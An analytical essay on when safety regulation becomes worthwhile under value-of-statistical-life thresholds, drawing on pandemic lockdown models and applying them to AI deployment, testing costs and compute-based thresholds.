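At the threshold this net benefit is zero, so *u* − 1 − ln *u* = 0.2. Solving numerically gives *u* ≈ 1.772, so the threshold is 12.5 × 1.772, or about $22.2 million. Regulation at this threshold costs 500 × ln(1.772) ≈ $286 million, plus $100 million for the laboratory, or $386 million in total, and reduces deaths from 40 to about 22.6.

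The two policies tie at this point because the 17.4 deaths averted, at $22.2 million each, are worth the $386 million that the rule costs. Its net benefit is zero, the same as doing nothing. Spending any amount in between is worse than either. A regulator who spent half as much, $193 million, would have $93 million left after paying for the laboratory. That would avert about 6.8 deaths, worth $150 million, for a net loss of $43 million.

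The next table gives the best policy at several values of life, with and without the laboratory.

| VSL | Best spending, no fixed cost | Deaths left | Best total spending, $100m fixed cost | Deaths left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $0 | 40 | $0 | 40 |
| $14m | $57m | 35.7 | $0 | 40 |
| $22m | $283m | 22.7 | $0 | 40 |
| $22.3m | $289m | 22.4 | $389m | 22.4 |
| $30m | $438m | 16.7 | $538m | 16.7 |

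With the laboratory, doing nothing is optimal at every VSL in the health department's range, the highest of which is $21.5 million. Once the VSL passes the threshold, the laboratory does not change how many deaths the regulator should avert.

The threshold depends on whether the regulator can still avoid the fixed cost. If the $100 million were a single payment that the government had already made and could not recover, it would not count toward the cost of keeping the rule, and the threshold for keeping it would be $12.5 million. At a VSL of $14 million, the rule would then be worth keeping even though it might not have been worth introducing.

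Fixed costs can also fall on each firm separately. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) models a rule that costs every regulated firm a fixed sum plus an amount per unit of output. Depending on the numbers, it can be best to regulate all firms, none, or only the most productive ones, which spread the fixed sum over more output. The fixed sum is a reason to exempt small firms, but Kaplow finds that a higher fixed cost need not justify a higher exemption threshold. Exempt firms do more harm per unit, and some firms cut their output to qualify.

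Kaplow's model also shows that when a product does more harm than good, compliance costs can raise welfare by driving it off the market, even if the rule doesn't make it any safer. An analyst who counts all of that lost production as a cost, but leaves out the harm it would have caused, will set the threshold too high.

The same jump appears in *Mechanism Design for Investment Regulation under Herding* (2026), which studies investors who copy one another. Regulating them has a constant cost, and the benefit grows as they copy one another more strongly. If regulation can ever be worthwhile, the best policy is no regulation when the copying is weaker than a certain threshold and full regulation when it is stronger.

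### When only strict rules work

Optimal spending can jump from zero even without a fixed cost. Some rules accomplish almost nothing until they are strict, perhaps because users can easily get around a mild restriction. Suppose that a different rule for the same product averts 40*x*² ÷ (*x*² + 300²) deaths for *x* million dollars. Spending $100 million averts four deaths, at $25 million each. Spending $300 million averts 20, at $15 million each, and spending $600 million averts 32, at $18.75 million each. The lowest possible cost per death averted is $15 million, at $300 million of spending. The threshold is therefore a value of a statistical life of $15 million, at which the optimum jumps from nothing to $300 million.

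Starting small is a poor way to find out whether such a rule is worthwhile. At a VSL of $20 million, a regulator who tried only the $100 million version would see a net loss of $20 million and might reasonably abandon the rule, even though the $300 million version would have produced a net benefit of $100 million.

A penalty can fail because it is too small. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), a developer that would prefer to keep its model closed faces a penalty unless it makes the model open enough. If the penalty is at or below a critical level, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed. A small penalty meant to change what developers do may therefore have costs and no benefits, while a slightly larger one works. The paper is not directly about deaths, but a fine for skipping a safety test could fail for the same reason.

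Economists call problems like these non-convex, meaning that they have more than one locally best policy. They are familiar in environmental economics. *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, a chapter of a textbook on environmental policy, shows that strong enough harmful side effects can replace a single optimum with several. Aspri, Beretta and colleagues (2020), in *Mortality Containment vs. Economics Opening*, found the same kind of jump between no containment and a substantial lockdown in a pandemic model.

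### Small disagreements near a jump

Suppose two officials are deciding on the rule with the laboratory, and one values a statistical life at $22 million and the other at $22.3 million, a difference of less than 1.5%. The first would choose no regulation, while the second would spend $389 million a year and avert about 17.6 deaths. Without the laboratory, the first would spend $283 million a year and the second $289 million, a difference of only $6 million.

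No study could show which official is right, because published estimates of the VSL differ by far more than 1.5%. The decision also depends on how effective the spending is, which nobody is likely to know to within 10% for a new AI safety measure. If each million dollars were 10% less effective at preventing deaths, the threshold would rise from $22.2 million to about $24 million, and both officials would choose to do nothing.

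The first official calculates that the $389 million programme is less than $3 million worse than doing nothing, and the second that it is less than $3 million better. A small error in the VSL can reverse the policy, but measured by the decision rule, the resulting loss is small, because near the threshold the two policies are almost equally good.

That holds only for the total, though. The choice of policy still determines whether seventeen or eighteen people a year live or die, and the people who pay for the rule are probably not the same people. When the priced benefits and costs nearly cancel, the effects that the analyst left out should decide the choice, so it would be a mistake to treat $22.2 million as a strict cutoff. Counting the injuries that the rule prevents would favour the programme, and so might considering that bystanders never agreed to the risk. Under the White House's order,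 agencies should weigh effects that they cannot easily quantify.

### The threshold as a minimum risk or a minimum number of people

People who argue about AI often disagree more about the risk than about the value of a life, and the same condition can be solved for the risk instead. If *N* people use the product and each has a probability *p* of dying from it in a year, then *N* × *p* people die without a rule. In the version with no fixed cost, regulation is worthwhile only if

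VSL × *N* × *p* × 0.002 > 1, or equivalently *N* × *p* > 500 ÷ VSL

with the VSL in millions of dollars. At a VSL of $10 million, the product has to kill more than 50 people a year before the first dollar of safety spending is worthwhile. Suppose that it has 20 million users, so that 40 deaths a year is a risk of 2 in a million for each of them. The regulator should act if the risk is above 2.5 in a million, or if the risk stays at 2 in a million and the number of users grows beyond 25 million.

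Including the laboratory raises the 500 to about 886. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per statistical life, the rule is worth having if the product would otherwise kill more than about 62 people a year.

The minimum number of people exists only because this rule costs the same however many people use the product. That is roughly true of testing an AI model before release, since the same test protects a thousand users or a hundred million. It isn't true of seat belts on school buses, because doubling the number of buses doubles both the deaths that belts could avert and the cost of fitting them. The number of buses cancels out, and only the risk on each bus matters. Monitoring an AI system's conversations probably falls in between, because part of the cost grows with use.

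### Dependence on the available rules

The threshold is the lowest cost per death prevented among the rules being considered, so adding a rule can lower it and removing one can raise it. In the example with three versions of a safety rule, removing the light version raises the threshold from $6 million to $10 million. At the health department's low value of $6.6 million per life, the best choice then switches from the light rule to no rule, even though neither the product nor the value of a life has changed.

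Adding a cheap option can remove the case for not regulating in the same way. Suppose disabling one feature of the AI product would prevent one of the 40 deaths each year and cost $6 million. The VSL above which some regulation is optimal falls to $6 million, so at a VSL of $10 million the regulator should disable the feature. The other 39 people still die each year, and the VSL needed to justify the laboratory rises slightly, from $22.2 million to $22.7 million, because there are fewer deaths left to avert.

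The Alabama researchers estimated that seat belts on school buses would bring the state a net loss of $104 million to $125 million. Of the 19 school-age children who died each year in crashes involving school buses, 14 were pedestrians near the loading zone, and the researchers concluded that money spent on safer loading zones would save more lives. Their estimate was therefore an argument against belts, but not against all spending on school bus safety.

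An agency may also have fewer options than a government. NHTSA sets standards for vehicles, while states and school districts decide how to spend much of the money for pupil transport, including money for training drivers and pupils. The agency left the decision on seat belts to them, and by the petitioners' count six states had laws requiring belts on large buses. The groups that wanted a federal rule replied that thirty years of leaving the decision to states and districts had failed. NHTSA thought that a state that declined to buy belts had decided what was best for its own needs.

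The result therefore depends heavily on who draws up the list of options. An analyst who costs only an elaborate licensing scheme for AI, and finds it too expensive per death averted, has shown only that this scheme fails at the chosen VSL. To conclude that no regulation is optimal, the analyst would also have to rule out cheaper options. The White House's order requires agencies to consider some alternatives, such as user fees, marketable permits and better information for the public. But the search can never be complete, and a single cheap rule that the analyst missed is enough to overturn the conclusion.

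## The pandemic models in which the threshold appeared

In the spring of 2020, governments closed much of their economies to slow the spread of Covid-19, and economists tried to work out how much closure was justified. Aspri and colleagues modeled this as the decision of a single planner who weighs deaths from the virus against lost production. In their model, the planner's optimal policy jumps from no containment to a substantial lockdown.

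### How the model works

The model tracks shares of the population from day to day. Susceptible people who catch the virus become exposed and are contagious without symptoms for about five days. Two-thirds of them then fall ill, and the other third never develop symptoms. About 2% of those who fall ill die, and everyone else who was infected recovers in about a week. Sick people mostly isolate, meeting others at a tenth of the normal rate. With these numbers, each early case infects about two other people, and an epidemic that nobody tries to stop kills about 1% of the population.

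The planner controls the opening level, *c*, which is 1 when there are no restrictions and falls towards 0 as society closes. New infections are proportional to *c*, but output falls more slowly:

output = *c*^(1/3) × share of the population able to work

Everyone can work except the sick and the dead. Cutting contacts by 10% reduces output by 3.5%, and halving them reduces it by 21%. Aspri and colleagues based the exponent of one third on a comparison between the fall in output in several countries during the first lockdowns and the fall in the virus's reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. The estimates run from 0.13 for the United States in late March 2020 to 0.55 for Sweden, so one third is only a rough middle value.

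The planner chooses *c* to make the total loss over 460 days as small as possible:

daily loss = (1 ÷ output − 1) + *a* × deaths that day

Here full output is 1, deaths are a share of the population, and *a* is the social cost of a death. The output term is zero when the economy runs at full capacity and rises more than proportionally as output falls, so a deep slump counts for more than a long mild one with the same lost production. The period runs from January 2020 to early April 2021, by which time the researchers expected a vaccine or treatment. Because the model measures output in days of full production, *a* = 10,000 means that one death costs about 10,000 days of average output per person, or 27 years' worth.

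### Two policies that tie

In the simplest version, the planner can impose one lockdown, which starts on day 85 (March 25) and stays at the same level until the end. When *a* is about 7,833, no lockdown and a lockdown with an opening level of 84% tie for the lowest loss, and any level between them is worse. The planner should leave everything open if *a* is slightly lower and close a good part of the economy if it is slightly higher.

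The tie comes from the way contagion responds to restrictions. In the simplest epidemic model, if each early case infects *R* others, the share of people who eventually catch the virus, *z*, satisfies

*z* = 1 − exp(−*R* × *z*)

With *R* = 2, about 80% of people catch the virus. With *R* = 1.5 the share is 58%, and with *R* = 1 the epidemic never takes off. If restrictions last from the start until the virus dies out, cutting contacts by a quarter lowers *R* from 2 to 1.5, which spares about 21% of the population and costs 9% of output. Cutting another quarter of the original contacts lowers *R* to 1, which spares a further 58% and costs a further 11%. The second step is far better value, but the planner can't take it without taking the first. Once *R* is below 1, few infections are left to prevent, so further restrictions mostly just reduce output.

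The cost per death averted therefore falls and then rises as the lockdown gets stricter, much as it did for the hypothetical AI rule that works only when it is strict. The problem is non-convex because deaths and lost output together make a loss curve with two low points. Which one is lower depends on *a*. In the abstract of the 2021 journal version, Aspri and colleagues suggest that the sudden change might explain why people proposed such conflicting policies during the pandemic. That is plausible for people who valued a life at close to the threshold, though many of the arguments in 2020 were about how deadly the virus was.

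### The main case

For their main case, the researchers set *a* at about 10,000, a value at which they expect a single best policy. The best opening level for one long lockdown is 76.7% at that value.

| | No lockdown | Milder than optimal | Optimal | Stricter than optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening level | 100% | 87.4% | 76.7% | 46.6% |
| Deaths, share of population | 1.03% | 0.63% | 0.26% | 0.11% |
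| Annualised output loss | 1.78% | 11.28% | 19.45% | 43.67% |
| Total loss | 129.5 | 88.5 | 75.8 | 130.6 |

The optimal lockdown prevents three-quarters of the deaths and raises the output loss from 1.78% to 19.45%. The strictest lockdown prevents more deaths but is slightly worse than doing nothing, because closing that much of the economy for a year costs so much.

The opening level of 76.7% appears to measure output rather than contacts. The reported loss of 19.45% fits an economy running at 76.7% of normal output for 375 of the 460 days, and Aspri and colleagues treat the figure as an output level when they convert their results into money. If it were the level of contacts, output during the lockdown would be 0.767^(1/3), or 91.5% of normal, and the loss would be far smaller. Output at 76.7% of normal implies contacts at 0.767³, or about 45% of normal. This also fits their finding that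 the optimal lockdown holds the reproduction number slightly below 1, since 45% of two is 0.9. The lockdown is therefore much more severe than "76.7% open" suggests, and the same is probably true of the 84% in the tie.

In the main case, the best opening level depends only weakly on *a*. Raising *a* from 8,000 to 20,000 lowers it from 78.4% to 71.4%. A planner who is far from the threshold can be wrong about the value of life by a factor of two and still choose nearly the same lockdown.

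The result depends more on which lockdowns the planner can choose from. Many countries closed sharply in March and partly reopened some weeks later. With an opening level of 50% until day 120, the best level afterwards is 90.1%, which leaves deaths at 0.63% of the population and costs 12% of output. The researchers also tried a sharp lockdown followed by two more, with full reopening in between. The best version costs 7.4% of output, but 0.77% of the population dies. Making the two later lockdowns much stricter raises the cost to 9.2% and leaves deaths slightly higher, because the outbreak restarts later among people who are still susceptible. By the planner's measure, the long moderate lockdown is better than all of these, although no country had adopted it when the researchers wrote.

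### What the lockdown costs per life

To check whether *a* = 10,000 is reasonable, the researchers applied their results to France, which had a GDP of $2,778 billion and 67 million people. They report a cost of $1.758 million per life saved, but their stated inputs give $1.19 million. A loss of 21.2% of annual GDP is $589 billion, and a fall of 0.74 percentage points in mortality is about 496,000 lives. The fall in mortality would have to be only 0.5 points to give $1.758 million.

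The 21.2% loss is also slightly too low, because it compares 375 days of reduced output with a 365-day year of full output. Correcting this raises the loss to 23.9%. But the epidemic would have reduced output somewhat even without a lockdown, and deaths in the main results fall by 0.77 points instead of 0.74. With all three changes, the cost per death averted is again about $1.2 million.

That is below every official value discussed earlier, including the British figure of about $2.4 million and the OECD's world average of $2.7 million. It is also less than half the French value of about €3 million, which Aspri and colleagues thought too high for this purpose because 71% of the dead were over 75. EPA and the OECD recommend against adjusting for age, and an analyst who followed that advice would find the lockdown easily worth its cost.

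At the planner's own price for a death, though, the lockdown looks marginal. For France, 10,000 days of output per person is worth about $1.14 million, a little less than the $1.2 million that each averted death costs. Without discounting, the planner should therefore prefer to do nothing, and the sensitivity test with no discounting does give a best opening level of 100% in the main case. Discounting favours the lockdown because an unchecked epidemic kills people within a few months, while the lost output is spread over a year.

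The researchers say they discount at 4%. If that is an annual rate, it reduces a cost incurred five months later by less than 2%, which seems too little to reverse the comparison. They also call their rate "very high" and find that it affects the results more than any other parameter, so the simulations may have discounted more heavily than 4% a year. Either way, the main case is weak evidence of exactly where the threshold lies.

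It would also be a mistake to treat the French figure scaled down by 7,833/10,000 as the threshold value of life. The tie comes from a run with almost no discounting and what the researchers call a "suitable choice" of other parameters. That run must have used different settings from the sensitivity tests, because a higher price per death can only strengthen the case for a lockdown. With no discounting, the tests favour no lockdown at 10,000, but in the tie a lockdown is already as good as doing nothing at 7,833.

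Aspri and colleagues conclude that doing nothing is never best when the value of life is large enough, and that the values most countries imply are large enough. Part of their evidence is that the lockdowns governments imposed imply values in line with those actuaries use. That is a little circular as a defence of those lockdowns, since an overreaction would also have implied a high value of life. The official values are stronger support, because governments set them for other purposes before the pandemic and they are well above $1.2 million.

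### When a higher value of life only means a longer lockdown

Not every pandemic model contains a jump. Alvarez, Argente and Lippi (2020), in *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lockdown*, let the planner change the share of people in lockdown every day. People in lockdown produce nothing but still make half their usual contacts. The researchers start with a value of life of 20 times annual GDP per head, which would be about $1.3 million in the United States. The best policy then starts two weeks after the outbreak, has 60% of people in lockdown after a month, and lowers that to 20% after three months. It costs about 8% of one year's GDP.

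When a life is valued at 30 times GDP per head, the planner takes a bit more than six months to end the lockdown. At 80 to 140 times, a very strict lockdown lasts about nine months, and 15% of people are still in lockdown a year later. Across this range, the planner always chooses some lockdown, and a higher value of life makes it longer and stricter. A switch from no lockdown to some lockdown could still occur at a lower value.

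The modellers used very different values for a life. Alvarez and colleagues started with 20 years of GDP, a low number they chose because most victims had fewer years left than the average person. According to *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic*, that equals 30 years of consumption, while EPA's standard figure equals about 240. Barlow, Marshall and Tyson (2021), in *Optimal shutdown strategies for COVID-19 with economic and mortality costs*, used the ordinary Canadian value of about C$7 million for British Columbia.

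A corner solution does appear when Alvarez and colleagues change an assumption about hospitals. In their main version, the virus becomes deadlier as more people are infected at once, because hospitals fill up. Slowing the epidemic then saves lives even if just as many people eventually catch the virus, so a mild or short lockdown has some benefit. When they assume a constant death rate, this benefit disappears, and they find that the best policy is no lockdown. The model of Aspri and colleagues also has a constant death rate, and its lockdown must stay at one level for a year. Both features make mild policies look bad, which probably explains much of why the jump is so visible there.

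The value placed on life can also affect whether a lockdown is worth starting without affecting whether it is worth extending. In a study of Belgium, de Palma and co-authors found that the lockdown had a negative net benefit if lost years of life were given a low value, and that extending it had a negative net benefit even if they were given a high one. Someone could therefore have supported the lockdown and opposed its extension while placing the same value on life.

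### Suppressing the virus or giving up

The threshold also depends on how long a lockdown has to last. If the planner suppresses the virus until a vaccine arrives, each day of waiting adds to lost output but hardly changes the number of lives at stake. In the main case of Aspri and colleagues, the lockdown averts deaths worth 77 days of national output at *a* = 10,000, and it prevents the loss of about six more days of output to illness and death. Keeping the economy at 76.7% of normal output costs 0.233 of a day's output per day. Without discounting or the extra weight on deep slumps, suppression is therefore worthwhile only if the vaccine is less than about 357 days away. Doubling the value of life extends this limit to almost two years.

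If the vaccine is further away than that, the planner should switch from suppression to mitigation, which means letting the virus spread but slowing it enough to protect hospitals. A small change in the expected arrival date can move the best policy from a severe lockdown to a light one, even though the value of life hasn't changed.

The state of the epidemic when the planner starts can have the same effect. Suppression protects nearly everyone if very few people have caught the virus, but once half the population has had it, far fewer people remain to protect, and the same lockdown may not be worth its cost. Between these cases there can be a starting point, which control theorists call a Skiba point, where suppression and letting the epidemic run are equally good. Near that point, starting a few days later, with more people infected, can change the best strategy from suppression to letting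 the epidemic run.

Slow reopening makes such ties more likely. A government can shut restaurants overnight but can't order them to rehire their staff as quickly, so a lockdown causes some losses however short it is. These losses act like the fixed cost of the testing laboratory in the earlier example. In the simulations of *The unintended consequences of inconsistent closure policies and mobility restrictions during epidemics*, the best level of closure also switches from none to full, with no intermediate values.

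### A model in which the value of life hardly matters

Rachel (2020), in *An Analytical Model of Covid-19 Lockdowns*, reached almost the opposite conclusion, that the best lockdown of the general population in this model is nearly independent of the VSL. Rachel argues that economists can draw conclusions from a basic epidemic model without settling on a figure for the VSL.

This is because Rachel assumes no vaccine or cure will ever arrive. A general lockdown is too expensive to keep forever, and once it ends the virus spreads again unless enough people are immune. If each early case infects two others, half the population has to catch the virus before it dies out. No temporary lockdown can get below that, however highly the planner values a life. An unchecked epidemic infects about 80%, because many people are still infectious when it passes the halfway mark. A lockdown can therefore prevent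 only the deaths among the extra 30%.

Preventing them takes a short, well-timed lockdown. The planner waits until infections are high, then closes the economy so that the epidemic stops close to the halfway mark. The right time to start depends only on the virus's basic reproduction number and how much a lockdown reduces it. The VSL affects when the lockdown should end, but moving the end date barely changes the number of deaths. Rachel finds that for any reasonable parameters the planner should reduce deaths to the lowest achievable number. This is also a corner solution, at the opposite extreme from doing nothing. A low enough VSL would presumably still make even a short lockdown too expensive, but Rachel doesn't consider a VSL that low reasonable.

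Much of the disagreement between Rachel and Aspri and colleagues arises because only the latter expect a vaccine. Their planner can save three-quarters of the people who would otherwise die, because the model assumes that anyone who avoids the virus for 460 days is safe. This takes a year of lost output, so the price of a life matters a great deal. Rachel's planner can save at most three-eighths, but at little cost. Rachel also assumes a constant death rate and a cost that rises in proportion to the lockdown's strictness, and warns against applying the results directly. Limited hospital capacity or the prospect of a vaccine would make it more dangerous to wait for infections to climb. The first vaccines were arriving by December 2020, when Rachel finished this version, so the assumption of no vaccine was already out of date for Covid-19. It might still suit a disease for which nobody expects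 a vaccine.

The models also differ over what people would do without a lockdown. Aspri and colleagues assume that people carry on as before unless the planner intervenes. But many people stay at home when a virus is spreading, so a lockdown prevents fewer deaths and reduces output by less. Including this caution in a model doesn't settle whether a government should do more or less. Rachel includes it and finds that people may distance themselves too much, because their caution slows the epidemic and makes it last longer. Brotherhood, Kircher and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Age-based Policies for Pandemics*, also include it. They attribute an 80% reduction in American deaths to voluntary precautions and the lockdown together, but find that the best lockdown would have been stricter than the one the United States imposed, especially for the young.

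A cheaper measure can matter more than any of these assumptions. Rachel finds that if the government can identify and isolate infected people, it should start at once and never stop, because few people are infected at any time and each has to isolate only briefly. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that a test showing who has recovered and can safely return to work is worth about 2% of a year's GDP. Options like these can lower the threshold, as the option to disable one feature did for the hypothetical AI product.

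## Applying the threshold to AI deployment rules

A government deciding how widely people may use an AI system faces much the same choice between output and deaths as the pandemic planner. Aspri and colleagues did not write about AI, so the middle column of this table is an inference, and some rows are better supported than others.

| Pandemic model | AI deployment rule | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Opening level, *c* | Share of deployment allowed | Good, if the regulator can limit use by degrees |
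| Infections | People exposed to a dangerous system | Loose, because exposure need not spread |
| Lost output | Forgone AI production | Good in principle, but hard to forecast |
| Social cost per death, *a* | VSL | Close |
| Days until a vaccine | Time until a safety fix | Poor, because nobody can name a date |

The social cost per death matches the VSL only when the loss of output is small, because the pandemic planner gives deep slumps extra weight. A rule on one AI product would barely reduce national output, so the difference between the two would not matter. It could matter for a pause on all AI in an economy that relied on it.

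The row on infections changes the result most. Suppose an AI product adds $1.5 billion a year to output and kills 40 people a year, and the regulator can allow any share *c* of its current use. As in the pandemic model, output varies with the cube root of *c*, because the least valuable uses go first. Deaths fall in proportion to *c*, because one person's risk doesn't depend on how many others use the product:

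annual value of the product = $1.5 billion × *c*^(1/3) − VSL × 40 × *c*

Cutting the least valuable uses of AI costs $12.5 million of output per death averted, so no regulation is optimal when the value of a statistical life (VSL) is below that threshold. At a VSL of $12.6 million, the optimal policy allows 98.8% of uses. At $14.2 million it allows 83%, which averts about seven deaths a year. The optimal share falls gradually as the VSL rises above the threshold.

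In the pandemic model, the jump came from contagion, which made a moderate lockdown much better value than a mild one. Some AI harms, such as a malicious program that copies itself between computers, could spread similarly. For most others, a jump would need a different cause.

### What could make the AI problem jump

Testing and licensing have fixed costs. In the earlier example, a $100 million laboratory raised the threshold from $12.5 million to $22.2 million and made the best level of spending jump from zero to $386 million. Actual compliance costs can be much lower. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act costs up to €400,000 for some systems and makes development up to 17% more expensive. At about $1.15 to the euro and the OECD's European VSL of $8.4 million, €400,000 per system is worth paying if it averts at least one death for every 18 systems.

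Users may also move to systems that the rule doesn't cover. Suppose a rule halves the risk from the product that kills 40 people a year, but some users switch to an unregulated system three times as dangerous as the original product. If 10% switch, deaths fall to 30. If 20% switch, deaths return to 40, and if more do, the rule causes more deaths than it prevents. If users tolerate restrictions up to some point and then leave in large numbers, a slightly stricter rule could eliminate the whole benefit. Kaplow cites evidence of a similar shift under American air pollution rules, where production moved to small new plants that inspectors rarely visited, and air quality worsened.

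Some of the movement may be only a change in legal classification. High compliance costs give companies a reason to avoid the AI Act, while fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue give them a reason to obey its wording. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that this combination makes "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, attractive. A company that redesigns its product to fall outside a legal category pays for the redesign without making anyone safer.

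### A weak rule that makes AI less safe

A rule can reduce safety even if everyone obeys it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a general-purpose developer that builds an AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer brings the model to safety level *g*, and the specialist brings the finished product to level *f*. In the simplest version, revenue equals *f*, the developer receives a share *k* of it, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

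developer's profit = *k* × *f* − *g*²

specialist's profit = (1 − *k*) × *f* − (*f* − *g*)²

With an even split and no rule, each company adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each earns 0.1875. If the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety because the specialist must still meet the minimum. The specialist then earns almost nothing, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49.

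That calculation holds the revenue split at half, but in Laufer and colleagues' worked example, the companies renegotiate it. The developer then gets 88% of the revenue and does half the safety work, while the specialist only breaks even, but the product still reaches just 0.49.

The same formulas allow a fall much larger than 0.01. If the companies split the revenue evenly, the developer stops investing once the specialist's minimum passes 0.375. Raising the minimum from 0.37 to 0.38 would therefore cut safety from 0.5 to 0.38, and safety would not exceed its unregulated level until the minimum passed 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires in this way for any revenue split that gives both companies a share. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the developer takes a larger share.

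If lower safety means more deaths, no value of a statistical life can justify a rule in the range where it lowers safety. A regulator who tried a weak version first might wrongly give up on regulation, as could happen with the earlier rule that works only when it is strict.

By contrast, setting minimums for both companies, 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, doubles safety and raises each company's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without a binding rule, the companies would not reach this outcome, because the specialist would gain by cutting back after the developer had invested. Taken literally, these figures mean that the rule has a negative cost to industry, so it passes at any VSL, even zero.

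It would be rash to rely on that. The model assumes that revenue rises with safety, which is plausible for a hospital buying a diagnostic tool but less so when customers can't judge safety or when the people at risk are bystanders. Laufer and colleagues also solved nearly 50,000 versions in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and again found that some rules backfire and others benefit everyone. The mechanism is believable, but these are simulations of assumed costs with no data from real companies, so nobody knows how large the effect would be.

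### A direct attempt to apply the VSL to AI

In *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, Herzog (2024) used the VSL to ask how strictly governments should regulate AI. In the theoretical part, a regulator chooses how intensively society uses AI. More use adds to welfare at a diminishing rate and to risk at an increasing rate, so an intermediate level of use is best for what Herzog calls "normal" risks. The regulator can also buy protection against existential risk, up to a fixed maximum, and the best choice is to buy either none or the maximum.

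The model produces this corner solution because every unit of protection costs the same and slows the growth of risk by the same amount, so if one unit is worth buying, all of them are. Most safety measures have diminishing returns, and adding those to the model could make an intermediate amount of protection best. Herzog interprets the result as a choice between prohibiting a technology and leaving it alone, and favours prohibition for the riskiest uses. The algebra doesn't support this interpretation, because the all-or-nothing choice applies to protection, and the model assumes that AI use is never zero.

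Herzog's simulation multiplies a VSL of $9 million by 8 billion people, which gives $72 quadrillion, and then by the probability of harm. (One passage puts the VSL at $9 billion, but the arithmetic uses $9 million.) A benchmark probability of 0.001% gives an expected cost of $720 billion. To improve on the benchmark, Herzog fits a curve to American productivity growth from 1950 to 2034, projects it to 2100, and converts slow, medium and fast growth into probabilities of 0.002%, 0.004% and 0.006%. The expected cost is then $1.44 trillion to $4.32 trillion, equivalent to 160,000 to 480,000 deaths. Herzog expects the benefits of AI to exceed this cost and recommends little or no regulation for all but the highest-risk uses.

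The recommendation doesn't follow from the numbers. Comparing AI's total harm with its total benefits can show whether the world is better off with AI, but a regulator needs to know how many deaths a particular rule would avert and what it would cost. Averting a tenth of the deaths in the low-risk scenario would be worth $144 billion, so a rule that did this for $20 billion would be worth far more than it cost. Herzog's own benchmark test favours safety measures that cost less than the expected harm, so the larger figures from the simulation strengthen the case for regulating.

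The probabilities are also hard to believe. Productivity statistics don't record AI accidents, and how often AI will kill people can't be estimated from a growth forecast. Herzog deliberately used a high value for the whole world, $9 million. With the OECD's world average of $2.7 million, the range would be about $430 billion to $1.3 trillion.

### Small deployments and large ones

If a testing regime costs $100 million a year and the VSL is $10 million, the regime has to avert at least 10 deaths a year to justify its cost. Suppose each user of an AI product has a 2-in-a-million chance of dying from it in a year, and testing halves this risk.

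| Users | Deaths averted | Value of deaths averted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | $1m | −$99m |
| 10 million | 10 | $100m | $0 |
| 200 million | 200 | $2bn | +$1.9bn |

The regulator should require the test only for products with at least 10 million users. Each user of a smaller product faces the same risk, but there are too few users to justify the cost of the test.

The number of users is a good cutoff only if products are about equally risky. A drug-dosing system with 50,000 patients, each facing a 1-in-1,000 annual risk of death from it, would kill 50 people a year. Preventing half of those deaths is worth $250 million a year, so the system should be covered even though few people use it. Ideally the cutoff would depend on expected deaths, but regulators rarely know those in advance.

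Most AI-specific thresholds in January 2025 were instead based on the number of operations used to train a model, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training with 10^26 operations at about $100 million, so a threshold at that level leaves out individuals and small organisations. But the cost of training a model doesn't determine how many people use it.

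In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that computing power can be a poor guide to risk, but think it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate AI systems well. They also distinguish limits on what developers may do from rules about process, such as registering a model or reporting incidents. Process rules are usually much cheaper, and a badly placed cutoff mainly creates some unnecessary paperwork. If registration costs $100,000 a year and the VSL is $10 million, registration needs to avert only one death per century to justify its cost. An exemption may therefore be justified for the $100 million test but not for registration.

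Companies also adjust their size to stay exempt. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* describes how French labour rules that begin at 50 employees have left an unusual number of firms with exactly 49. An AI developer might stop training just below a cutoff, or train a smaller model and then improve it in ways the law doesn't count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes closing part of this loophole by counting the computing power used for later fine-tuning if it exceeds 15% of the amount used in the original training.

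Society can benefit when firms stay small to avoid a rule. In Kaplow's model, a regulator can set the cutoff just below the output of the largest firm, which then cuts production to stay exempt. A firm at its most profitable size loses almost no profit from a small cut, while the harm falls in proportion to output. Nobody pays compliance costs, and society gains. Regulation with a well-chosen exemption is therefore always better than no regulation in this model, however high compliance costs are. The result assumes that enforcement costs the government nothing, and it would fail if the lost customers moved to a more dangerous supplier. Still, a limit on size may be worthwhile when a testing requirement is not.

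### When a rule rejected today passes later

People generally pay more for safety as they become richer. If the VSL grows faster than a rule's cost per death averted, a rule that fails today will eventually pass. The number of years this takes is

ln(cost per death averted today ÷ VSL today) ÷ (growth rate of the VSL − growth rate of the cost)

For the testing laboratory, the cost per death averted at the threshold is $22.2 million, compared with the American transport VSL of $14.2 million. If the VSL grows by 2% a year after inflation and the cost stays the same, the rule passes in about 22 years. If the cost also grows, by 1% a year, the rule passes in 45 years. If both grow at the same rate, the rule never passes. More users would bring the date forward, since the same laboratory would protect more people.

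Models of long-run growth show similar patterns. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a "pivot to safety", in which richer societies accept slower growth for a better chance of survival, and cites the rising share of spending on health as evidence. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a planner who sacrifices no consumption for safety until a certain date, then a growing share. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more.

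In an illustrative run that starts in 1949, the planner spends nothing on safety until around 2050. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the settings partly to make the graph clear, so that date is not a forecast. The planner would spend something from the start if the first dollar of safety spending were effective enough.

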